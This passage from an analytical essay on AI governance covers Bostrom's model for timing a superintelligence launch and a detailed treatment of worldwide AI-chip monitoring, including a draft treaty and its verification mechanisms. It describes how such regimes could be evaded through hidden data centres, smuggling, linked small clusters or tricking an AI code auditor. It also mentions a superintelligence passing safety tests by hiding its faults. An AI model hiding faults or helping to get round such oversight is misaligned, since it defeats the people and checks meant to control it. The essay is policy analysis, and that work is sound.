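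His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence today with never launching one. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. With it, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97 per cent. This limit is high mainly because the model assumes a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

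He then allows for waiting. Safety research reduces the risk of a launch by a fixed proportion each year, but people go on dying in the meantime. The best moment to launch is when another year of research would no longer save enough expected life to make up for a year of deaths. If m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful one and s the rate at which the risk is falling, Bostrom's formula amounts to launching once the risk is down to

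(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s).

He sets m₀ at 2.5 per cent and m₁ at 0.07 per cent, which correspond to life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years. If research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, the model recommends launching when there is still a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone. The recommended delays vary widely:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
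|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 31 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* prints 14.3 years instead of 31, but a commenter on the forum version recalculated the figure, and the formula does give 31.4.

In the model, a long delay is best only when the starting risk is high and research lowers it fairly slowly. If research lowers the risk quickly, a short delay is enough. If research lowers it very slowly, launching at once is best in the model even at a 50 per cent risk, because people would die during the wait while the risk barely fell.

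The model overstates the harm of delay because it assumes too high a death rate. The 170,000 deaths a day amount to about 62 million a year, or some 0.76 per cent of the people alive. The model assumes that 2.5 per cent die each year from the start, because it treats a life expectancy of 40 years as a constant risk of death. In reality, most of those deaths lie decades ahead. With the actual death rate, the same rule would mean waiting until the risk fell to about 6 per cent. If the risk started at 20 per cent and fell by 10 per cent a year, that would take roughly ten years instead of eight months.

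Bostrom adds several refinements, and some of them greatly change the best length of delay. At a starting risk of 50 per cent and progress of 1 per cent a year, the best delay in the basic model is zero. It becomes 29 years if people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before it. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best delay is zero again. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

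### Why a fixed date does worse than a test

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the first AGI exists, because researchers could then study the real system and use it in their work. He therefore suggests developing AGI quickly and pausing before wide deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In most of his scenarios, the best pause at that stage lasts from a few months to a few years.

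He then drops the assumption that everyone knows how dangerous the system is. At the start, its risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, with an average of 50 per cent. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the system's risk, so a system with a 20 per cent risk fails 20 per cent of the time. If they tested the system before making any improvements, one pass would lower the average estimate from 50 to about 20 per cent, and one failure would raise it to about 80. The tests are crude, but they can separate terrible systems from tolerable ones.

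Bostrom compares the best fixed pause with the best policy that responds to these tests. The responsive policy does better in all eight of his scenarios. In one, it doubles the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years while the risk rises slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent, because systems that keep passing don't have to wait for a date chosen with bad systems in mind. The gains are small, at most 3.6 per cent in his measure of expected value, and he attributes this partly to the tests being weak and infrequent.

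This is another case of option value. Information is worth having only if someone can act on it, and Bostrom stresses that decision-makers must be willing and able to respond to test results. A treaty that banned superintelligence for exactly twenty years would stay in force whatever evidence emerged in year three. An enforcement system that no one could switch off would make all later evidence useless. The result also depends on tests that a dangerous system can't reliably pass by hiding its faults, but a superintelligence might be able to pass them that way.

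### What changes if future people count

Bostrom deliberately counts only the interests of people who already exist, a version of the "person-affecting" views that Greaves discusses. On this view, the only loss from extinction is the remaining lives of about eight billion people. A permanent ban on superintelligence then looks almost as bad as extinction, because it leaves each person 40 years out of a possible 1,400. Its weight w in the formula above would be 0.97.

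If future generations count, extinction is far worse and a delay of a few decades matters far less, because people born after the delay lose little by it. Bostrom argued in 2003 that from this impersonal perspective even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction, and he has left an updated version of that analysis for future work. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) finds that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who care about their own survival should accept a higher one.

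Even a little concern for future generations can greatly delay the best launch date. The commenter who corrected the table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked what would happen if people gave up 10 per cent of their expected lifespan for those generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, the best launch date moves from 8 months to 11 years away. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. People who care even slightly about their distant descendants would probably think this worthwhile.

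### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds it striking that Bostrom, a philosopher known for emphasising the far future, now leaves it out. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under attack. The bold claim would be that the world should hurry, and the modest one that a certain calculation has a certain result. Bostrom does write that the analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy, and in the forum discussion he says it isn't the view he would endorse all things considered. He thinks ethics is complicated enough to be worth studying one part at a time. That is a fair defence of the method but a weaker one of the surgery comparison, which the paper presents as the appropriate one without adding that it applies only if future people don't count.

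Häggström also objects that the model measures people's well-being and ignores most of what they want. He suspects that the average person would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a thousand years of life. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues similarly in the comments that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom replies that people also care about their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch. His reply covers the point about relatives but not the one about the world ending, which he says belongs in the analysis he has postponed.

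A heart patient consents to surgery, which raises the question of who should decide whether to build superintelligence. Häggström thinks developers should first have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and finds it "shockingly elitist" that the paper does not discuss consent. Bostrom answers that one can work out the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. Both are right, but the objection about consent applies equally to drastic safety measures. No one would hold a referendum before a pivotal act, and a permanent enforcement system would govern everyone born after it began, none of whom could have consented to it.

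Other commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complain that the model has too few possible outcomes. It includes only ordinary life, very long life and death, but one commenter thinks an attempt at alignment that almost succeeds might leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. That would count against launching early and against any safety measure that gave one group such control. Another objects that medicine might stop ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would justify longer delays and models a steep fall in death rates, but he does not estimate how likely it is.

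### When the probabilities are guesses

Neither superintelligence nor a world inspectorate has ever existed, so no one can observe how often the first kills everyone or the second becomes a tyranny. The figures that go into these formulas are opinions, and multiplying them doesn't make them more reliable. The danger is greatest when tiny probabilities are multiplied by enormous stakes. Häggström recalls an earlier calculation of Bostrom's, in which cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least as much as saving a hundred million lives. The thought of politicians taking it literally makes him "extremely uneasy". By that arithmetic, a strike that killed millions would be justified if it made extinction very slightly less likely, and no evidence could show whether it had.

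Averaging people's estimates doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose one adviser puts the target risk at 2 per cent and another at 40, and both think that a measure would remove 80 per cent of it but has a 5 per cent chance of causing an irreversible disaster. The measure would raise the total risk from 2 to 5.4 per cent on the first adviser's figures, but lower it from 40 to 12.6 per cent on the second's. A government that averages the two estimates gets a target risk of 21 per cent and adopts the measure, almost entirely because of the second adviser's estimate. If they had disagreed about the measure's own dangers instead, the adviser more worried that it would lead to tyranny would have had the same advantage.

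Break-even values are more useful than averages because they show how wrong an estimate has to be before the decision changes. The second adviser would still support the measure at a target risk of 10 per cent, so the two need only settle whether the risk is nearer to 2 per cent or to 10. They could also change the measure to give an 80 per cent chance of undoing its failure in time. The total risk would then be 1.4 per cent on the first adviser's figures and 8.9 per cent on the second's. Each is lower than that adviser's estimate of the risk of doing nothing, so the two could support the same measure without agreeing about how dangerous AI is.

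They would still have to agree about v, the chance of undoing a failure. The first adviser needs it to be at least 68 per cent. A proposer has most reason to exaggerate this figure, and v is hard to check in advance, because a constitution or shutdown procedure may work perfectly in every drill and still fail against someone determined to stay in power.

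## Worldwide monitoring of AI chips: the case for it and how it would work

The best-known argument for worldwide surveillance is about technology in general more than AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it can't put a ball back once it has drawn it.

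Bostrom's main example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could build. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if some glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have had the same idea sooner or later, and no government could have confiscated all the glass and metal. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In today's population that would be more than 8,000 people, each able to destroy a city.

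Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some discovery will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition has three features. No state can watch its people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from committing a terrible crime. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. Finally, people and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

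Bostrom doubts that anyone could change people's motives enough, so he concentrates on policing and global governance. Police who could intercept anyone preparing a mass murder would protect a country from home-made bombs, but they couldn't stop a foreign government with a strong incentive to strike first. A world authority that could enforce treaties would restrain governments, though it couldn't by itself find someone building a bomb at home. Some dangers would require both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, any country that refused to watch its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, would put everyone else at risk.

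Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how far such policing might go. Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software analyses the pictures and sound in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. The software blurs intimate body parts, and people may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them. If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world output. Bostrom doesn't predict that price, but he thinks cheaper cameras and better AI may soon make the system affordable, and that savings on crime could then exceed the cost.

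Bostrom doesn't say anyone should build a global surveillance network. He leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says little about the dangers of surveillance, which he considers well known, and offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments. He worries about timing, because a surveillance network takes years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. Governments could build the network in advance and leave it mostly unused, but he concedes this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later ruler could switch on.

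Bostrom more modestly suggests starting with the fields where a black ball seems most likely, for example by tracking their key materials. That works for a material like plutonium but not for one like glass. The most advanced AI currently depends on specialized chips, which are much closer to plutonium in how easily they can be tracked.

### Why AI chips are possible to monitor

A compute regime would control who may use AI chips worldwide and for what purposes. In Chapter 8 of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce.

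Very few factories can make these chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that these factories need, and two or three companies make most of the special memory. China is developing its own supply chain, but inspectors at a fairly small number of plants could still count nearly all new AI chips.

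Chips already in use are harder to count, but large collections of them are easy to spot. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. An H100 draws 700 watts, so a data centre with 100,000 of them needs 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect its substation, power lines and waste heat. Sixteen H100s need only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home electric-car charger. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

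They also think that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled there in 2024 and 2025 alone. But with current methods, anyone training a leading model on smuggled chips would have to gather thousands of them in one place, where they would be much easier to notice.

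### A draft treaty

Scher, Barnett and their co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their plan is the most detailed of its kind and includes the full text of a treaty. The treaty would stop anyone from building superintelligence until it was safe, which they think could take decades.

The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country by offering access to AI chips and threatening sanctions. The two would form an Executive Council that could act only by consensus, and they could later admit other members. A technical body under the Council would coordinate inspections. In an emergency, its director could tighten the limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. American and Chinese intelligence agencies would also check compliance separately, since neither country would trust the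 other's word.

The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or a trillion trillion arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, used about three times that much. The 50 to 100 models that had passed the limit by then could stay in use, but no one could modify them with more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. A developer who planned a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show inspectors the code and data, use only approved methods, and wait for written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission, and the technical body could make exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology.

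A limit on operations is useless if people can train in secret, so the treaty also limits private collections of chips. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them at a declared site that inspectors could enter. They would still own the chips and could use them over the internet. At a realistic but optimistic speed, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which gives these training times:

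| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When governments should have registered clusters of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

Someone with 16 chips at home could therefore reach the lower threshold in a week but would need two years to reach the size at which training is banned. The timetable starts with the largest sites because they are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. The timetable doesn't quite match the treaty's articles, which give states 120 days to gather every cluster above the limit. If the smallest clusters took two years to find, a hidden one with 90 chips could complete five training runs of the banned size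 before anyone found it.

Governments would look for existing chips using sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity data, informers and undercover purchases. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making chips. Owners would have to give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Countries outside the treaty would normally receive no chips.

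Inspectors would then have to determine whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones, because people could keep using existing AI services. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow cables would prevent training while still letting existing models run. Inspectors could also measure power use, install cameras, and rerun some of the declared computations to see whether the results matched. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owners would have to switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would need to be on site at first, because monitoring features built into chips could take another two to five years to become secure enough.

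A state that suspected another of cheating would ask for an explanation, due within five days. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the first state could request an inspection of the suspected site, and the other would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's approval. Penalties would range from closer monitoring to surrender of the chips and economic sanctions, and as a last resort members could sabotage or bomb the data centre. But the Council could approve an inspection only by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own sites. This makes the formal procedure weakest against the two countries most able to break the treaty, although a veto would look suspicious and their intelligence agencies would still be watching each other.

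The treaty would have no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt once alignment researchers have spent years solving problems, experts agree that the resulting methods would work on a superintelligence, strong controls on misuse are in place, and an internationally monitored project is ready to proceed cautiously. The draft articles include none of these conditions, so ending the halt would depend on the United States and China agreeing to do so.

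Scher and colleagues say their thresholds are only best guesses and warn that progress in AI could make the plan less effective. They concentrated on training because in August 2025 it wasn't obvious that existing AIs could do much to advance AI research. If existing AIs can do such research, inspectors also have to monitor what those AIs are doing, which the researchers consider much harder. METR's estimate that AI now accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests that this is already a problem. A treaty signed in 2027 would probably have to be more intrusive than the one Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025.

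### Why the treaty restricts research

Limits on chips become less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues assume the slow end of Barnett's range, where the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year. Even at that rate, after four years a model that once needed 10²⁴ FLOP would need about an eightieth of that, and 16 chips could train it in nine days instead of two years. Eventually people could train dangerous models on ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues don't know whether anyone could monitor home computers and think it is "certainly not morally desirable" to try. Doing so would bring a compute regime much closer to Bostrom's Panopticon, and restricting research into better training methods is partly a way to avoid that.

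Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A new kind of AI, one of the developments on Barnett's list, could bring a larger jump.

The treaty would therefore restrict work on better general-purpose training methods, on training across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips and ways of making them. No member state could fund, teach or publish research the technical body prohibited. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal. That boundary would be hard to draw, because a method developed to analyse proteins may also improve language models.

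Such a ban may be enforceable partly because few people can do this research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) puts the number of people relevant to frontier development in the thousands or tens of thousands. He guesses that making the research illegal would reduce effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, since most researchers and investors obey the law, but he calls the figure speculative.

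The chip limits alone wouldn't catch researchers who continued. Scher cites Barnett's finding that about half of the innovations used in two leading models were developed with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, and the treaty would let anyone keep 16 without inspection. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would eventually need more chips to test theirs. But inspectors who waited for that would miss the early work, and to find it they would have to check on people.

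### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could help. Five of them would prevent or discourage violations, and the others would detect them. He groups them by target, such as secret projects or known companies, but they can also be sorted by how far they reach into private life:

| Reach | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Chips, factories, data and models (10) | Monitoring chip design tools; monitoring chip factories; classifying what chips are doing; restricting chips to approved models; checking training runs for new methods; checking training data; testing models for unexplained improvements; preventing the development of AIs that can do AI research; preventing their spread; keeping existing methods and data secret |
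| What people volunteer or learn (3) | Whistleblower channels and rewards; public orders from leaders to comply; teaching researchers the rules |
| The work of AI organisations (6) | AI review of code; resident auditors; signed statements from several employees; registering research plans; review before publication; keeping records for inspectors |
| Individual researchers (4) | Monitoring software on work devices; secure workplaces without personal devices; interviews; lie detectors |
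| Homes, private communications and the public (5) | Search warrants; spying on likely violators; spying to find unknown violators; sting operations; scanning what people ask AI systems and what the systems answer |

Whistleblower rewards intrude very little and already work in finance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For AI, Scher proposes adding anonymous reporting channels and perhaps asylum for informants and their families.

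Measures inside AI organisations also have precedents. The US nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978, and many companies already run monitoring software on their employees' computers. Having outsiders oversee the monitoring, some of them from a rival country, would be new. To protect trade secrets, an AI could read a company's code and tell inspectors only whether the code contains a forbidden method. The inspectors would then need to be sure that the AI saw all the code and that no one had tricked it.

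Lie detectors are a much weaker tool. The CIA and the National Security Agency test all their staff with them, but scientists have not shown that they are reliable for screening. Suppose that 20,000 researchers take a test and 100 of them are breaking the ban. If the test catches 80 per cent of the violators and wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else, it will flag 80 guilty people and 1,990 innocent ones. Scher thinks that even a weak signal could be a reason to investigate, but about 96 per cent of the people flagged in this example would be innocent.

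Scanning conversations with AI systems would affect the most people, because it would cover everyone who used a monitored service. AI companies already scan for some prohibited uses, and Scher thinks they could easily add AI research to the list. Proving to foreign inspectors that the scanning covered everything would be much harder. He suggests that software read the conversations and pass only suspicious ones to a human. This resembles Bostrom's Panopticon, but it would cover only what people typed to an AI.

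Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at finding secret projects. Whistleblowing is among the least intrusive mechanisms in the table, while spying is among the most intrusive. Which one governments rely on may depend on how much research AIs do themselves. A secret project now needs human experts, any of whom might report it. Once AIs can do the experts' work, it will need only hidden chips and a few people to look after them, so there will be fewer potential whistleblowers and more reason to spy. Monitoring AIs raises fewer moral objections than monitoring people, but AIs are easy to copy and hard to find. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge, and he warns that governments could misuse many of the 28 mechanisms for political repression.

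### Lighter versions

Some proposals would use only part of this monitoring system. The least demanding would require developers to report what their systems can do. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) finds no technological obstacles to such reports, to tracking chip shipments or to inspecting data centres. A report can warn a government of a dangerous system, but often only after the developer has finished training it.

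AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further by proposing to station inspectors inside laboratories and data centres, where they could question employees and examine the hardware. It compares an unapproved training run under these conditions to taking off from a runway without air-traffic control noticing. The comparison is fair for known sites, but a hidden data centre would have no inspectors to notice the run.

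Aguirre would build the controls into the chips, much as a modern phone can refuse unapproved software or lock itself after a theft. A chip could report its location and connect only to other chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. It could also run on a licence for a fixed amount of computation and stop when the licence ran out. With such chips, governments could use far fewer inspectors to enforce caps on the compute that goes into an AI system. However, whoever issued the licences could switch off any AI in the world by declining to renew them. This version would therefore burden researchers less but concentrate more power in the hands of the issuer. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues rated the technological readiness of this kind of hardware control as low, meaning that not even working prototypes existed.

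Another option is a moratorium on making new AI chips. Rival states could easily verify that a factory had shut down, and no one would have to inspect what anyone else was computing. But the world would lose everything useful that the new chips could have done, and a moratorium would not remove the chips that already exist.

### What exists in late 2026

Methods for checking a chip's location have advanced the most. A server at a known location sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated this method on H100s.

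On 30 November 2026 Nvidia began requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States to run software that checks where their chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The system uses reply times and data from the servers, and covers more than 100,000 processors. Nvidia announced the change shortly before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions in Congress about advanced chips reaching China, according to The News International's *Nvidia announces new chip tracking rules before Jensen Huang's Capitol Hill testimony* (2026). Location checks are therefore already in use, but this system relies on software, and Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough to withstand a determined state.

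American law mostly restricts who may buy chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on chips for data centres abroad, and it took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) lists five countries for which exporters would now need licences: Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. The aim is to stop Chinese customers from using data centres there over the internet.

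The proposed Chip Security Act would require location checks for exported AI chips. In mid-November Congress was still negotiating it as part of the annual defence bill, with a final text due in December (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement and could choose methods such as inspections, company statements and signals from the chips. Rehman objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" inspections, which owners could prepare for, whereas nuclear inspectors can arrive at short notice. The semiconductor industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but a congressman says Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that it could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*,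 2026).

The bill stops well short of Aguirre's controls. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the bill's supporters, quotes a clause saying that the law does not require a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside a permitted area. The Senate has passed a separate bill to create a whistleblower programme against chip smuggling (Fang, 2026, *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling*). The programme includes financial awards, so the mechanism at the top of Scher's list may be among the first that governments try.

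These American measures would make a compute regime easier to build, because someone would know where more chips were. But none of them limits how much training anyone may do. Their purpose is to keep chips away from China, the country whose consent the treaty needs most. They also give China no way to count American chips, which it would surely insist on doing before agreeing to a halt.

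## How worldwide monitoring fails, and the signs of it

Even if the United States and China overcame their distrust and signed a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, it might have to last for decades, while chips, training methods and governments all changed. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists fourteen ways in which a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Some could do their damage before inspections began. Campaigners might lose credibility if the disaster they warn of doesn't come, or governments might hear the warnings and decide that AI is a prize worth racing for. Other failures threaten a monitoring regime already in place, and most of these start slowly enough for outsiders to notice.

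### The limit on chips has to keep shrinking

The draft treaty's limit of 16 uninspected H100-equivalents protects less and less as training methods improve. If a model of a given ability needs a third as much compute each year, the same 16 chips can train it in a third of the time, so the limit has to fall to a third as well. The table covers the range of estimates that Barnett cites and shows how many H100-equivalents people could keep if governments wanted the same protection as at the start:

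| Years after the start | Compute needs fall 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.16 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.016 | 0.00007 |

The limit drops below a single H100 chip after two and a half years at the slowest rate and after eight months at the fastest. H100s are data-centre chips, but gaming computers contain similar, weaker processors. If a gaming computer has a tenth of an H100's computing power, the limit would fall to one gaming computer after about four and a half years at the slowest rate and fifteen months at the fastest. Barnett thinks controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible once a single home graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

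Governments could respond by policing research, to stop methods improving, or by policing smaller and smaller computers. If they did neither, the protection would lapse. Scher guessed that a research ban would leave at most a tenth of the previous effort. If a tenth remained and progress slowed in proportion, the limit would fall below one chip in 25 years at the slowest rate of progress, but in only about seven at the fastest. Progress might not slow that much, because AI systems could do some of the research that people had stopped. A halt meant to last for decades could therefore come to cover computers in people's homes, even with a fairly well-enforced research ban.

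Owners could also link small clusters over the internet. Sixty-three clusters of 16 chips contain about a thousand H100-equivalents, which could complete a banned training run in 12 days if the connections caused no delay. They currently cause long delays, but researchers keep publishing better methods. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the chip limit, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or having intelligence agencies do the detection. A memory cap would be the least intrusive option. Monitoring internet traffic would be much more intrusive, and he admits that competent adversaries might evade it.

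An early sign of this failure would be a model trained within the treaty's limits that matched models trained above them a year or two earlier. Inspectors could look for this by training a model to the same level of ability every year, using the best methods they knew of, and publishing how much compute it took. Scher and colleagues expect plenty of warning if progress is steady, but little if it comes in a jump. If officials asked for wider powers when the published figure had hardly changed, they might want those powers for some other purpose.

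### Capture by the people who run it

Whoever ran a compute regime would know where the chips were and who could do AI research, and would have the right to enter buildings and shut down computers. A government could abuse these powers without a coup, by issuing permits promptly to its friends and slowly to everyone else.

Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, concludes that worldwide surveillance isn't a good idea as things stand, even in the most favourable case, where good people run an effective system that voters have approved. Once the equipment is in place, using it against one more offence costs little, so governments are likely to keep adding offences. The system also gives people who want to do harm a reason to seek jobs in the surveillance service. If the system seems to work, governments may neglect other defences and be worse prepared when it fails.

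Scher and colleagues propose limiting abuse through multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and transparency. They point out that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research. But joint control by rivals would protect some people better than others. American inspectors would want to expose a secret Chinese training run, but they would have much less reason to object if China used the research rules to jail a dissident, especially if objecting put the treaty at risk.

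Prosecutors using inspection records in tax or protest cases would be a clear sign of capture. So would a refusal to publish how many permits the regime had denied and to whom. A less obvious sign would be if each of the two powers stopped criticising how the other applied the rules at home.

### Would the present course be worse?

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty creates some authoritarian risk, but argue that the current course carries far more. They expect a private company, perhaps with government help, to build superintelligence with very little public oversight. They write that if it were aligned, control would rest with "perhaps 1-10 individuals", who might use it to rule permanently. They don't explain the number, but it could describe a chief executive and a few colleagues.

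This argument works only if the superintelligence is aligned, because a misaligned one would obey no one and couldn't make anyone a dictator. But its proponents want a halt mainly because they think developers are not on track to align superintelligence. The more firmly someone believes this, the less they should expect a human dictatorship if development continues.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone eventually builds superintelligence with or without a halt. It has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned on the present course and an 80 per cent chance after a long halt. If it is aligned, there is a 50 per cent chance that its controllers seize permanent power. The halt itself has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a lasting tyranny. In the last column, governments also use the halt to cut the chance of a seizure to 10 per cent.

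| Outcome | Present course | Halt, no new safeguards | Halt, new safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The halt becomes a lasting tyranny | 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Superintelligence is misaligned | 90.0% | 19.6% | 19.6% |
| Controllers of an aligned superintelligence seize power | 5.0% | 39.2% | 7.8% |
| Total | 95.0% | 60.8% | 29.4% |

On these figures, the halt greatly reduces the total risk but increases the risk of tyranny, because it makes an obedient superintelligence much more likely. To keep the risk of tyranny at 5 per cent, governments would have to cut the chance of a seizure to less than 4 per cent. An optimist who thinks alignment is 80 per cent likely would see a 40 per cent risk of tyranny on the present course and about 10 per cent after a halt with new safeguards. The claim that the present course is more authoritarian than a halt is therefore most convincing to people who expect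 alignment to succeed, and they have the least reason to want a halt.

A halt also postpones the concentration of power without removing it. Scher and colleagues say it would allow time to set up the necessary institutions, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will set them up. They suggest a globally monitored development project as one condition for ending the halt. More people would watch such a project than watch a company today, but whoever directed it would hold the power that the treaty had kept from the companies. The treaty's Executive Council starts with two members, so this power might pass from a few executives to a few politicians who already command armies.

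Their argument is stronger for the period of the halt. Someone who captured a compute regime would still depend on inspectors and soldiers, who could refuse orders, and on AI no better than today's. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence might need no one's cooperation, so citizens would have a better chance of overthrowing someone who had only captured the compute regime. If a halt had lasted five years and no one had drafted rules on who would control the eventual superintelligence, that would be a strong sign that the halt was only postponing the problem.

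### The critics of Bostrom's surveillance argument

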